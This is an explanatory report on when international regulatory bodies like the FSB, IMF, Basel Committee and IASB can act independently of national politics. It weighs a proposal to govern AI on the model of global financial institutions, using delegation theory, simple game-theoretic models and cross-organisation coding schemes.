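# When international regulatory bodies can work independently of national politics

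## International regulatory bodies and what independence means

International regulatory bodies are organisations, networks and committees that write, monitor or apply rules meant to hold in many countries. These rules cover how much capital a bank must keep against losses, how a listed company reports its profits, and how telephone and computer networks connect across borders. Governments founded many of these bodies and supply their members and much of their funding. Some still have a reputation for working independently of national politics, and a well-known proposal for governing artificial intelligence (AI) relies on that reputation.

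In August 2023 the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group and its founder, Ian Bremmer, proposed governing AI in a similar way to the global financial system. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) pointed to three financial institutions: the Financial Stability Board (FSB), where finance ministries, central banks and regulators look for weaknesses in the world's financial system; the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks; and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. The paper described their work as macroprudential, meaning that they guard the financial system as a whole rather than single banks. It argued that this kind of governance operates "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises it as "too important a public good", and that a similar arrangement for AI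 "would do the same".

In the same month, Bremmer took the comparison to a wider audience in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, with Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposed three new regimes, one of them under a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB. Bremmer and Suleyman were more guarded about politics. They wrote that states should keep a final veto over policy decisions and that governments must prevent capture, in which firms steer the body meant to regulate them. If each state holds that veto separately, a body stays independent of national politics only as long as no state uses it.

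In GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence*, Bremmer says the United States, China and Europe work together in these institutions despite their conflicts because global finance is too important to break. Bremmer wrote in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* that the aim for AI is to reduce risks "without getting bogged down by everyday politics and geopolitics".

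### Four kinds of body

The IMF is a treaty organisation. *International Authority* (2017), a study of the powers of seventy-six such organisations, defines them as formal organisations with a permanent staff, in which three or more states make decisions together under a written contract. At the IMF, a country's votes depend mainly on its quota, the sum it subscribes, and most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast. The IMF's Articles of Agreement also require its head office to be in the territory of the member with the largest quota.

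Central banks and supervisors can also agree on standards without a treaty, as a network of regulators. One such network is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the main global standard setter for bank safety. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page of Poland's financial supervisor KNF. Under the committee's *Charter*, members decide by consensus. Their decisions have no legal force, but members promise to write the standards into their national rules by an agreed date. Lawyers call such standards soft law, which takes effect only when national authorities adopt it. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* describes wide adoption of the standards, both among members and in countries without a seat on the committee. The FSB is similar, but its members include finance ministries as well as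 central banks and regulators.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), part of the private, not-for-profit IFRS Foundation, writes rules for company accounts. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to apply them, according to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The foundation's trustees, not governments, appoint the IASB's members. A Monitoring Board of public authorities oversees the trustees.

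The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a scientific panel that assesses the state of climate science but writes no rules. Governments draw on its reports when they negotiate. *International Authority* does not count it among the treaty organisations and groups it with temporary secretariats and commissions. The IPCC matters here because Bremmer and Suleyman want a panel of the same type for AI, with what they call "scientific (and geopolitical) independence".

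### Independence from whom, and over what

A body is independent if it can decide differently from what a given government wants. *International Authority* collects several definitions from political scientists. Haftel and Thompson's centers on insulation from other political actors, "especially states", while Abbott and Snidal's centers on acting with some autonomy "within defined spheres". Under either definition, a claim of independence is incomplete unless it specifies from whom and over which decisions.

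The IMF is more independent of a small member than of the United States, and more independent of the United States on ordinary business than on some major decisions. On ordinary business, the other members can outvote any single country. But the United States holds 16.5% of the votes, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, so it can block any decision that needs an 85% majority, such as a fundamental change in how the Fund values special drawing rights, its own reserve asset. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* describes this veto over some major decisions as unique to the United States.

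International regulatory bodies are hardly ever independent of all their member governments together. All the IMF's powers belong to its Board of Governors, where a finance minister or central bank governor usually represents each country. Members also appoint or elect the directors of the Executive Board, which can remove the Managing Director at any time. At the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the members make every decision, and the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) requires it to report to the G20's finance ministers, central bank governors and leaders. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, still reports to the G20, most recently in his *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). Governments that agree among themselves can redirect or close any of these bodies, so the 2023 claim is only plausible if it means a narrower kind of independence.

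Eurasia Group seems to have meant independence from rivalry between great powers, so that quarrels over territory, trade or weapons do not alter what the body decides about banks. The member list in the FSB's charter, last amended in 2018, includes the finance ministries and central banks of the United States, China and Russia. That is limited evidence of such independence, since a rival can keep its seat and still obstruct decisions. The FSB decides by consensus, which allows any member to do this.

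A regulatory body can be independent of governments without being independent of industry. The IFRS Foundation's trustees, for example, describe it as free from undue influence by any single jurisdiction or stakeholder group, and their report also lists companies and audit firms among its funders. A foreign ministry may have little influence over such a body, while the firms that apply its standards have more. This funding does not prove capture, and the IASB takes its technical decisions in public meetings after public consultation. The distinction also matters for AI, because Bremmer and Suleyman would involve AI developers in making the rules from the outset.

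### Written rules and actual conduct

A body's formal independence is what its written rules on membership, voting, staff and money grant it, while its actual independence is how independently it behaves. Under the IMF's strict staff rules, employees owe their duty to the Fund alone, and each member government must "refrain from all attempts to influence any of the staff". The Executive Directors, who run the Fund day to day, are also officers of the Fund and not merely envoys. Yet according to a history the IMF itself published, how far directors act independently of their governments varies greatly between seats and over time. Directors serving at the same time work under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain the differences between them.

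Most theories trace independence to delegation, in which governments (the principals) hand decisions to a body (the agent). An agent with its own staff has information and goals that its principals lack, and some freedom to act on them. *International Authority* separates delegation from pooling, in which states keep the decision among themselves but give up their individual vetoes, for instance by accepting majority votes. By these measures the Basel Committee looks weak on both delegation and pooling, because most of its secretariat is officials on temporary loan from its members and it decides by consensus.

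Gehring (2023), in *International Organizations as Group Actors*, argues that such bodies can still gain independence through their procedures. A body needs to form beliefs about the world, set goals, make decisions and act on them, and at each stage its procedures can make the outcome differ from the sum of national positions. An expert committee may reach a finding that no government previously held. Once members adopt detailed criteria, applying them may lead to an answer that some members would rather avoid in a particular case. A specialised subcommittee that applies the criteria leaves less room for bargaining than a meeting of ministers. Some decisions also have effects without any state carrying them out, as when the UN Security Council makes a use of force legitimate. The argument is theoretical. It establishes that member-run bodies can become independent to some degree, but not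 how many have.

Insulation is anything that keeps governments from steering a body's decisions, whether a rule about staff, a procedure of the kind Gehring describes, or governments' lack of interest in a technical subject. Soft law is another form of insulation. The FSB (2013) adopted articles of association under which its policy decisions are not binding, and members may recuse themselves at any time from work that conflicts with their own legal or policy frameworks. A government in that position has a good outside option, meaning what it can secure by leaving or ignoring a body. It can let experts settle the text of a standard because it decides later whether the text becomes law at home. The experts may then be quite independent in choosing the wording but have no control over adoption.

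### Public goods and club goods

"Public good" has a narrower meaning in economics than in the 2023 claim. It is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce for others. Financial stability comes close, since a country gains from calm markets whether or not its own regulators helped keep them calm. A club good also serves many users at once, but its owners can exclude outsiders.

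One body can supply both a public good and a club good. The FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, chose twelve financial standards to promote around the world. Financial stability was a public good, but seats in the Forum were a club good. According to Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016), the countries whose practices were supposed to improve had no seats, which weakened their commitment. Brookings treats this exclusion as a problem of legitimacy, the belief among those affected that a body has the right to make its decisions.

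The strict meaning is also a problem for Eurasia Group's argument. A country that cannot be excluded from a benefit has a reason to let others pay for it, so theory predicts neglect of public goods at least as much as protection. The IFRS Foundation's trustees call their accounting standards a "global public good". Yet they reported in *Trustees discuss strategic priorities transformation programme* (2025) that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions requiring the standards contribute to the IASB's funding. The trustees' annual report ranks funding first among the organisation's risks, and they are reducing the IASB from 14 members to 10. A body with few funders has more reason to listen to each of them, although a shortage of money is not itself political interference.

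### Three propositions to test

The 2023 claim contains three propositions, any of which could be true while the others are false. One is that the bodies are independent, which would be false if loans, standards or appointments regularly followed one government's wishes when these conflicted with the body's own criteria.

Public-good status is only one possible explanation for why governments leave a body alone. Its rules may be soft, or governments may face a coordination problem, in which every party gains by following the same rule and none gains by departing from it alone. If coordination is the explanation, interference should start when there is distributive conflict, meaning that each possible rule favours different parties and they disagree over which to choose. Another possibility is that the most powerful members simply like what the body does. A government that already gets its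 way has no reason to interfere, and outsiders cannot tell its restraint from respect for a public good.

The remaining proposition is that the cause, whatever it is, can be reproduced for AI. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves gave reasons to doubt this. They wrote that Washington and Beijing both see AI development as a zero-sum game, and that AI safety is only as good as the worst-governed country or company, so a body for AI could hardly work without both powers. Later assessments support their pessimism. Eurasia Group's *The Top Risks of 2025* (2025) lists faltering international cooperation on AI among the year's ten main dangers. Chatham House analysts attribute a standstill in talks on global AI governance to competition between the two powers. In their view, the United States sees no gain in constraining its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential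 model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. By February 2026, Bremmer was describing "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI (GZERO Media, 2026). In *Top Risks 2026*, Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) call the AI boom the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created, and find that it comes with "next to no governance, alignment, or coordination". This evidence does not refute a proposal that governments have yet to try, but it suggests that importance alone will not create such a body.

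Different kinds of evidence bear on these propositions. Theoretical models can show when a government gains by leaving a body alone, which makes the alternatives to the public-good explanation more precise, but they don't establish how common those circumstances are. Statistical comparisons can show whether organisations with more formal independence also act more independently. They are weak evidence about causes, because governments choose what to delegate and may delegate most where they care least. Natural experiments avoid this problem by using events that change a country's value to a great power for reasons unrelated to the body's work, then checking whether the body treats that country differently. Suitable events exist for only a few bodies. Case histories follow a single decision closely enough to identify who gave way and why, but historians study famous disputes more than routine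 work. Surveys and experiments measure legitimacy, but a body that respondents accept may still give in under pressure. Open confrontations test how much a body can withstand when a powerful government badly wants a different outcome. For AI, the only direct evidence is the short record of existing bodies. All other evidence applies by analogy, and only to the extent that the conditions that protected banking or accounting standards also hold for AI.

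## What theory predicts about when governments leave a body alone

A government that lets an international body make decisions gives up some control over the result, so it must expect something in return. The usual explanations are that it gains expertise, easier bargaining, and protection against its own later temptations. Each benefit gives the government some reason to leave the body alone once it exists, but some of these reasons are stronger than others.

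### Why governments delegate

The simplest reason for governments to leave a body alone is its expertise. An agency that follows bank failures or disease outbreaks in every member country learns more than a national ministry could alone. If governments overrule its findings whenever they dislike them, they lose the information they fund it to provide. Expertise protects a body's fact-finding better than its policy work, since a government can accept its figures and reject its advice.

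Delegation also saves governments from having to bargain over every case their agreement doesn't cover. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, measured both practices in 72 organisations as they stood in 2010. They found more delegation in organisations with many members or a broad range of policies, where negotiating each detail afresh would be most laborious. But members of organisations with a broad range of policies were less willing to pool authority by giving up their vetoes. Hooghe and Marks argue that this is because a broad remit is more likely to touch something voters at home care about. A narrow technical remit should therefore make it easier for a government to accept being outvoted.

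An organisation can have much of one kind of authority and little of the other. At the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, members decide by simple majority but give the staff almost no power. The secretariat of the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, drafts legislation and can take members to court, but every member keeps a veto over final decisions. Across the 72 organisations, the correlation between delegation and pooling was only 0.02.

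The last reason governments delegate is to make their promises more believable. A finance minister may favour strict bank supervision in general and still want an exception for one struggling bank before an election. A promise of strictness is more believable if the decision belongs to a body the minister cannot easily overrule. The government benefits here because it has lost control, which is not the case when it delegates to gain expertise or make bargaining easier. But a government that can hand over authority can usually take it back, so delegation binds it only if overruling the body would harm it more than breaking the promise directly.

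*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues) defines delegation as a grant of authority that the principals can revoke. It also distinguishes the discretion in an agent's mandate from the freedom the agent has once its principals apply their controls. The two can differ, so a broad mandate is weak evidence of actual independence. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, for example, had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little freedom, because the United States and other members of the Security Council pressed them constantly for particular results.

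Governments seem to prefer to grant independence in ways they can easily reverse. Gray and Hulvey (2021), in *Extending Autonomy*, studied agreements that protect international organisations from lawsuits in national courts, using a still incomplete dataset of 75 organisations. Organisations with more independence from their members as a group were less likely to have secured this protection from many individual countries. Gray and Hulvey argue that governments like bilateral agreements because they can cancel them alone, whereas reining in an organisation through its whole membership requires collective action.

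Scholars disagree about whether conflict between governments discourages delegation. Hawkins and colleagues expect less delegation when governments want different things, or when a body's voting rules do not match the distribution of power. In the formal model in *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, states likewise delegate only when their aims are fairly close and each is fairly sure what the others want. Otherwise they misrepresent their preferences to pull the common policy towards their own. But Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that delegation to outside bodies rises with the number of parties to an agreement and the differences between them. Almost half of the agreements in Koremenos's data, drawn from the United Nations Treaty Series, delegated something, most commonly the settlement of disputes. This may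 explain the different findings, because governments that distrust each other have good reason to want a neutral judge of what they have already agreed, but much less reason to let someone else make new rules.

### Three games between two governments

Suppose two governments, A and B, belong to a body that announces rules but cannot enforce them. Each government's temptation to interfere depends on what both gain from following the rule. The small games below put numbers on those gains, with A's payoff listed first in each pair.

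In a matching game, governments A and B each choose standard X or standard Y, perhaps two formats for exchanging telephone calls. Each gets 3 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Without a regulatory body, they may guess wrongly and choose different standards. Once a body announces X and each government expects the other to comply, both do better by complying, so the announcement enforces itself. Neither gains by steering the body towards Y, because matching on Y would also give each of them 3. Independence is easiest in this case because the governments do not mind what the body decides, and so leave it alone. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives air traffic control guidelines as one of very few international agreements that may largely enforce themselves.

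The rival-standards game changes only the payoffs for matching. If both governments choose X, A now gets 4 and B gets 2. If both choose Y, A gets 2 and B gets 4, perhaps because each country's firms hold patents on one of the standards. A mismatch still gives both nothing. If the body announces X, B still complies, since 2 is better than 0. But each government would now gain 2 from controlling the announcement, so governments compete over who writes the standard, including who chairs the committee, who votes, and which body gets the job. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, found disputes of this type over broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing by satellite. States had to choose among arrangements in which one side could do better only at the other's expense, and Krasner explained the results by their interests and relative power.

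A neutral body is still useful here. If it picks X half the time and Y half the time, each government averages 3, as in the matching game, and both avoid a mismatch. A government might accept an unfavourable decision for the sake of that average, but this depends on what it would get without a common standard. Suppose A has a home market so large that it would get 3 from a mismatch. A would then ignore an announcement of Y, which gives it only 2, and the body could achieve a common standard only by announcing X. A would not need to threaten anyone or even contact the body, because a sensible secretariat would work this out for itself. To an outsider, the choice of X might look like a purely technical judgement.

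In the cheating game, or Prisoners' Dilemma, the problem is instead the incentive to break an agreement. Suppose governments A and B have agreed on strict bank supervision, but either could quietly relax it to attract business. If both comply, each gets 3. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. In a single round, each government does better by cheating whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so an announcement would not change its choice.

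Repetition can rescue compliance. Suppose one breach ends cooperation for good, and let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. Permanent compliance is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Compliance is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, and therefore when

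*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In general, the threshold is the extra gain from cheating alone, divided by the difference between the payoffs from cheating alone and joint cheating. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham derive the same threshold from the same payoffs in *Discounted Repeated Games*, and show that it rises to 7/9 if cheating alone pays 10. The weight can also represent the chance of another round, as in the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − *w*), so a weight of 0.5 means two rounds on average.

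| Version of the cheating game | Lowest weight that sustains compliance | Expected rounds at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Joint cheating pays 2 instead of 1 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| Cheating alone pays 10 instead of 5 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| A breach stays hidden for one extra round | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| Cheating means overriding the body, at a cost of 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |

When cooperation ends, the governments fall back on joint cheating. Raising the payoff from joint cheating to 2 gives them a better outside option, which makes compliance harder to sustain even though the agreement is as valuable as before.

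A government's outside option can also change the terms of the agreement. Suppose both governments have a weight of 0.6 and only A's fallback rises to 2. A's threshold is now 0.67, so A will cheat. But if the body shifts 0.2 of the joint benefit from B to A, A's threshold falls to 0.6 and B's rises only to 0.55. Both then comply, because the body has favoured the government that could more easily leave. Fearon reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where the less a state loses when cooperation fails, the more likely it is that only agreements favouring it will be enforceable.

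The line about hidden breaches shows why governments might want an independent monitor. Prompt detection lowers the threshold from 0.71 to 0.5, and a monitor under A's control could not reassure B about A's conduct. Yet a government that plans to cheat has a strong reason to obstruct the monitor. The last line illustrates the commitment argument. If overriding a body reduces a government's payoff by 1, through lost reputation or domestic trouble, the weight it must put on the next round falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If the reduction exceeds 2, the government has no reason to cheat.

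Laboratory evidence suggests that these thresholds are closer to necessary than sufficient for cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices in such games. Cooperation was more common where theory allowed it, but passing the threshold was not enough to make most people cooperate. For one set of payoffs, the threshold is a continuation chance of one third. The estimates imply that at 0.5 only about half of experienced players would open by cooperating, compared with about 81% at 0.895. The percentages do not carry over to governments, because the players were individuals in a laboratory, but governments probably also need a continuation chance well above the threshold, since they too must guess what the other side will do.

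Most real negotiations combine the rival-standards game with the cheating game. Fearon argues that states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then face the problem of enforcing it, in trade and arms control as much as in finance. Governments that care about the future are easier to hold to an agreement, but they also bargain harder over its terms because they expect to live with those terms for a long time.

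Fearon's model puts a number on the resulting delay. Possible deals lie on a scale from 0 to 1, where A receives the deal's position on the scale and B receives the rest. A wants deal *x*, B wants the lower deal *y*, and each holds out while paying a yearly cost, *c*₁ or *c*₂, for having no agreement. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]),

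where *r* is the yearly rate at which they discount the future. With deals at 0.75 and 0.25 and costs of 0.25 each, the delay is 0.5/*r*. That is five years at a discount rate of 10% and ten years at 5%. A body whose standards are expected to last should therefore attract more political attention while it writes them than one issuing temporary guidance. Tingley, another political scientist, reaches a related result for cases where bargaining strength is shifting. A party that expects to be weaker later has more reason to choose conflict now the more it values the future.

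Fearon also points out that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. Because of this selection effect, the bodies that exist are disproportionately those with manageable enforcement problems, and their success may be a poor guide to a subject where nobody has yet managed to set up a body.

### Why importance is not enough

None of these results depends on how important the subject is. If every payoff in the cheating game is ten times larger, the threshold becomes (50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is still 0.5. In the rival-standards game, the same change raises the prize for controlling the body from 2 to 20. When a subject is more important, governments have more to lose from a breakdown, but also more to gain from cheating and from writing the rules.

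Eurasia Group's argument could still hold despite this if importance mainly makes breakdown worse. Lowering the joint-cheating payoff from 1 to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, reduces the threshold from 0.5 to 0.44. But once breakdown is worse than being cheated, a government that discovers a breach would rather tolerate it than end cooperation, so its threat to retaliate is no longer believable. This can give the boldest government an advantage over the rest.

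Public goods also differ in how contributions combine. With a summation good, such as lower greenhouse gas emissions, the contributions add up. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. Eradicating a disease is the standard example, because one country with an outbreak can reinfect the others. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. For example, one successful mission to deflect an asteroid would protect everyone.

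Suppose contributing costs a government 3 and the good, when fully supplied, is worth 4 to each of the two.

| Type of good | Both contribute | Only A contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation (each contribution supplies half) | (1,1) | (−1,2) | (0,0) |
| Weakest-link (both must contribute) | (1,1) | (−3,0) | (0,0) |
| Best-shot (one contribution is enough) | (1,1) | (1,4) | (0,0) |

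The summation good is another cheating game. B gets 2 if only A contributes and 1 if both do, and the threshold for lasting cooperation is again 0.5. Adding members tends to make the problem worse, and Hooghe and Marks cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that larger groups fall further short of supplying enough of a collective good. A body responsible for such a good needs inspectors and money, and governments that prefer to free-ride have a motive to keep it short of both.

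Weakest-link goods offer better prospects, because a government has no reason to hold back if it is confident that the other will contribute. If A thinks B will contribute with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. An independent inspector could supply that confidence, and honest governments would want the inspector left alone. But one government that cannot afford its share, or does not value the good, can block everyone else and demand concessions in return for its consent. Bremmer and Suleyman's remark that AI safety is only as good as the worst-governed country or company describes a weakest-link good. If they are right, the "zero trust" Bremmer later saw between Washington and Beijing is a direct obstacle to AI safety.

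For a best-shot good, each government would prefer that another pay, but one of them, usually the richest or most capable, will pay alone if it must. Its partners benefit but have little say in how the work is done. A body built around one such provider can be quite independent of every government except the provider.

### Power, bureaucracy and expert belief

The games treat governments as single actors with known interests and leave out many of the explanations scholars have proposed. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), Krasner listed five factors that researchers had used to explain international rules: self-interest, political power, shared norms and principles, custom, and knowledge. Disputes about the independence of regulatory bodies have mostly concerned power, knowledge, and the bureaucracies themselves.

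Accounts based on power start from the rival-standards game. If strong states choose the point of agreement, a body that seems independent may just be producing what they want. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the governments with the largest home markets, above all the United States and the European Union, determine whether a common standard comes about, because foreign firms must adapt to markets they cannot do without. When those governments agree, they choose whichever body suits them, and when they disagree, rival standards persist whatever the body recommends. Some scholars read the Basel Committee's first capital standard as a redistributive bargain of this kind.

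Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, uses a dataset of formal and informal organisations created since 1950 to argue that domestic politics in powerful states often leads governments to choose informal bodies. These bodies let independent regulators in those states keep control of their own international work, and can also help politicians get round opponents at home. On this account, a network of regulators can be well insulated from parliaments and still follow the preferences of a few strong national agencies, and its insulation has little to do with the public good it supplies.

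Power-based accounts can be tested only with separate evidence of what powerful governments wanted, preferably from before the body made its decision. A scholar who infers those governments' wishes from the decision itself will find great-power control everywhere.

In *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, Cortell and Peterson draw on Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's work on bureaucracies to explain where a staff's own aims come from. Doctors at the World Health Organization (WHO), for instance, share professional training and come to see themselves as guardians of public health everywhere, not merely as employees of their member states. The WHO issued travel warnings for the first time during the SARS epidemic. Cortell and Peterson trace the change to the organisation's medical staff, who still needed at least tacit support from some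 members. Officials on loan from governments are less likely to develop a common outlook, so the Basel Committee, whose secretariat is mostly on loan, would be a poor candidate for this kind of independence.

Staff who want something different from what member governments want may not be able to achieve it. Cortell and Peterson point to two features of a body's design: whether the staff can use their powers without prior approval, and which voting rules govern the members' response. Where members disagree and overturning a staff decision requires broad agreement, a few satisfied governments can block the reversal of a decision that the others dislike. This protection depends on conflict between governments, unlike in the matching game, where a body is protected because governments are indifferent.

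Barnett and Finnemore see drawbacks in such independence. They argue that bureaucracies develop pathologies, such as applying a general rule where local conditions make it useless, or coming to treat a procedure as more important than its purpose. They identify insulation as one cause, because staff who hear little from outside can keep repeating their mistakes. Ranjit Lall has since argued that states are the main source of failure. On either view, a body's independence from governments has to be measured separately from the quality of its work.

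Accounts based on expert belief begin earlier, with how governments learn what their interests are. Peter Haas uses the term epistemic community for a network of professionals who share beliefs about how a problem works, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. When such experts advise several governments, the governments may arrive at similar positions before they start to bargain. Fearon cites Haas's research in discussing how scientific agreement may lead governments to see gains from cooperation they had missed. Fearon's examples include the Mediterranean clean-up plan and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

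In terms of the games, experts change the payoffs that governments believe they face. They may persuade a government that joint compliance is worth 3 when it had assumed 1. This can turn an apparent conflict into a coordination problem, but it cannot settle who should bear the cost once everyone accepts the science. But governments choose many of the experts they listen to, so a community may be influential because it recommends what powerful governments already favoured. The best evidence for Haas's view would be a case in which experts changed a strong government's position even though the change disadvantaged it.

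### Predictions to test

These theories often lead to the same expectation on a quiet day, when a body issues a standard and nobody objects. They differ on what should happen when circumstances change:

1. If coordination keeps governments away, a body should work undisturbed while any common standard will do, and should come under pressure once its choice shifts money or market share between countries.
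2. If great powers are in control, a body should treat a country better when that country becomes more useful to one of them, even though nothing in the body's own criteria has changed.
3. When a powerful government's outside option improves, the body should move towards that government's position or lose its cooperation, sometimes without any open threat.
4. If bureaucracies have aims of their own, bodies with permanent staff, secure money and the right to act without prior approval should depart from governments' wishes more often than bodies that borrow their officials.
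5. If shared expert belief is what protects a body, decisions that are costly to powerful governments should survive while the experts agree and become vulnerable when they split.
6. If public-good status does the work, interference should decline as the good becomes more important, among bodies with similar distributive conflict and similar outside options.

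## Comparisons of rules, autonomy and performance across organisations

If permanent staff and secure funding make a body more independent, comparisons across many organisations should show it. Researchers need a numerical measure of independence to make these comparisons, and most have scored written rules, which anyone can look up and check. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall 2017) also scored everyday practice and found that practice often diverges from the rules.

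### Turning written rules into scores

Scholars long assumed that international organisations had some independence from states, but nobody measured it systematically. In *The Independence of International Organizations*, Haftel and Thompson (2006) drew on research into domestic and international institutions to identify several design features that give a body independence, and wrote rules for coding them. *International Authority* summarises their concept as covering insulation from other political actors, neutrality (acting as a third party in disputes), and the powers that member states have delegated. They coded a set of regional integration arrangements, such as trade blocs, and used regression analysis to test explanations for the differences between them. Because the study covers regional groups that open their markets to each other, it is a weak guide to global bodies that write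 technical standards.

Hooghe, Marks and their co-authors applied a broader scheme to the treaty organisations in *International Authority* for each year from 1950 to 2010. Coders work through thirty-four items for each organisation and record between 57 and 134 observations a year, according to *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017). They flag a score when the evidence is thin or contradictory, when a case falls between two categories, or when coders or outside experts disagree.

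Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, explain how these observations become a delegation score between 0 and 1:

1. Coders score each body by who sits on it. A secretariat gets 1 if its staff have international diplomatic status, swear an oath of independence, or work under a rule that forbids members to influence them. An executive board gets 0 if every member takes voting instructions from a government, 0.33 if at least half but not all do, and 1 if fewer than half do.
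2. They average the scores of the bodies that can put proposals on the agenda. They do this separately for six decision areas: admitting members, suspending them, amending the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members that don't pay, and making policy.
3. For the final decision in each area, they take the score of the most independent body that has a formal say.
4. They score the system for settling legal disputes on seven items, including whether it is compulsory, whether its rulings bind, and whether anyone other than a state can bring a case.
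5. They average the agenda, final-decision and dispute scores within each area, and then average the six areas.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is a simple case to score. Its Assembly of all member states votes the budget and elects the Council, which runs the organisation between sessions, according to the IMO. Governments fill both bodies, so both get 0. The secretariat gets 1, assuming that its staff meet at least one of the conditions above, as one would expect at a UN agency. The staff help the Council draft the budget and otherwise provide secretarial support. The agenda score is therefore (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for the budget and 0 in the other five areas, an average of 0.083. No independent body has a vote on any final decision, so that score is 0 throughout. If *J* is the score for dispute settlement, the total is

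(0.083 + 0 + *J*)/3.

With no dispute settlement, the IMO would score 0.03. With the dataset's average dispute score, 0.27, it would score 0.12, still below the median of 0.18. The method is also slightly crude, because the averaging gives the staff and the Council equal weight in drafting the budget, although Hooghe and colleagues call the staff a junior partner.

Across the dataset, governments delegate drafting and proposing far more readily than final decisions. The average score is 0.24 for setting the agenda and 0.05 for final decisions, where the median is zero. Hooghe and colleagues found only two secretariats that took final decisions. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community did so between 1952 and 1967, and the Commonwealth secretariat has decided since 2004 how to treat members that fail to pay. On dispute settlement, global standard-setting organisations and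 weak regional organisations cluster at zero. Among fifty-one organisations that existed throughout the period from 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

The total score averages six decision areas, so it is a poor measure of independence in any one of them. An organisation with complete control over policymaking and none over the other five areas would score 1/6, or 0.17, slightly below the dataset's average of 0.19. The separate policymaking score, which averages 0.28, is more useful for studying regulation.

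The larger limitation is that all these scores describe rules. *International Authority* compares this to studying speed limits instead of speeding, and defends the choice by arguing that unwritten rules last only while everyone agrees about them. Under the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, for example, members of the European Community accepted that a government could veto a decision touching a vital national interest. In 1982 Britain tried to block a deal on farm prices to win a smaller budget contribution. The other members refused to accept the veto, arguing that the interest had to concern the proposal itself, and Britain lost the veto it thought it had. Written rules are easier to verify, but governments can ignore them too, and a dataset built from treaties will not show when they do.

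### Bodies without a treaty

This dataset excludes most of the bodies that regulate global finance. Hooghe and Marks's team looked for organisations with their own address or website, a formal structure, at least thirty permanent staff, a written constitution or convention, and a decision-making body that meets at least once a year. An organisation could miss one of these criteria, but it could not be an offshoot of another organisation. The resulting list includes the Bank for International Settlements, the IMF and the International Telecommunication Union, but not the Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Board or the International Accounting Standards Board. The team chose these criteria partly because the coding requires many documents, and partly because they suspected that states pay more attention to organisations with some minimum of resources.

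Adding the missing bodies to the list would not solve the problem, because the scheme measures legal authority. To score pooling, in which states give up their individual vetoes, coders give a final decision 0.33 if members must reach consensus and 1 if a simple majority is enough. They multiply this score by 0.25 if the decision is not binding. The Basel Committee's final decisions on policy would therefore score 0.33 × 0.25, or about 0.08. This score fairly describes the committee's legal powers but would badly underestimate its influence, since countries have widely adopted its standards.

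Roger's dataset includes bodies without a treaty, but Roger did not use it to explain how independently they act. Linder and Rixen (2025), in *Explaining institutional change in global financial regulation*, study bodies closer to those that matter here. They built a quantitative indicator of institutionalisation, roughly how firmly established a body is as an organisation, and applied it to sixteen global regulatory institutions between 1967 and 2017. In their model, financial crises and doubts about legitimacy put pressure on these institutions to change, and the effect of that pressure depends on how institutionalised they are. Their three case studies also distinguish informal bodies from those based on a contract and those based on a treaty. Researchers can use these distinctions to compare financial bodies without excluding those that lack a treaty. But a firmly established body can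 still follow its members' wishes closely, so institutionalisation cannot replace a measure of independence.

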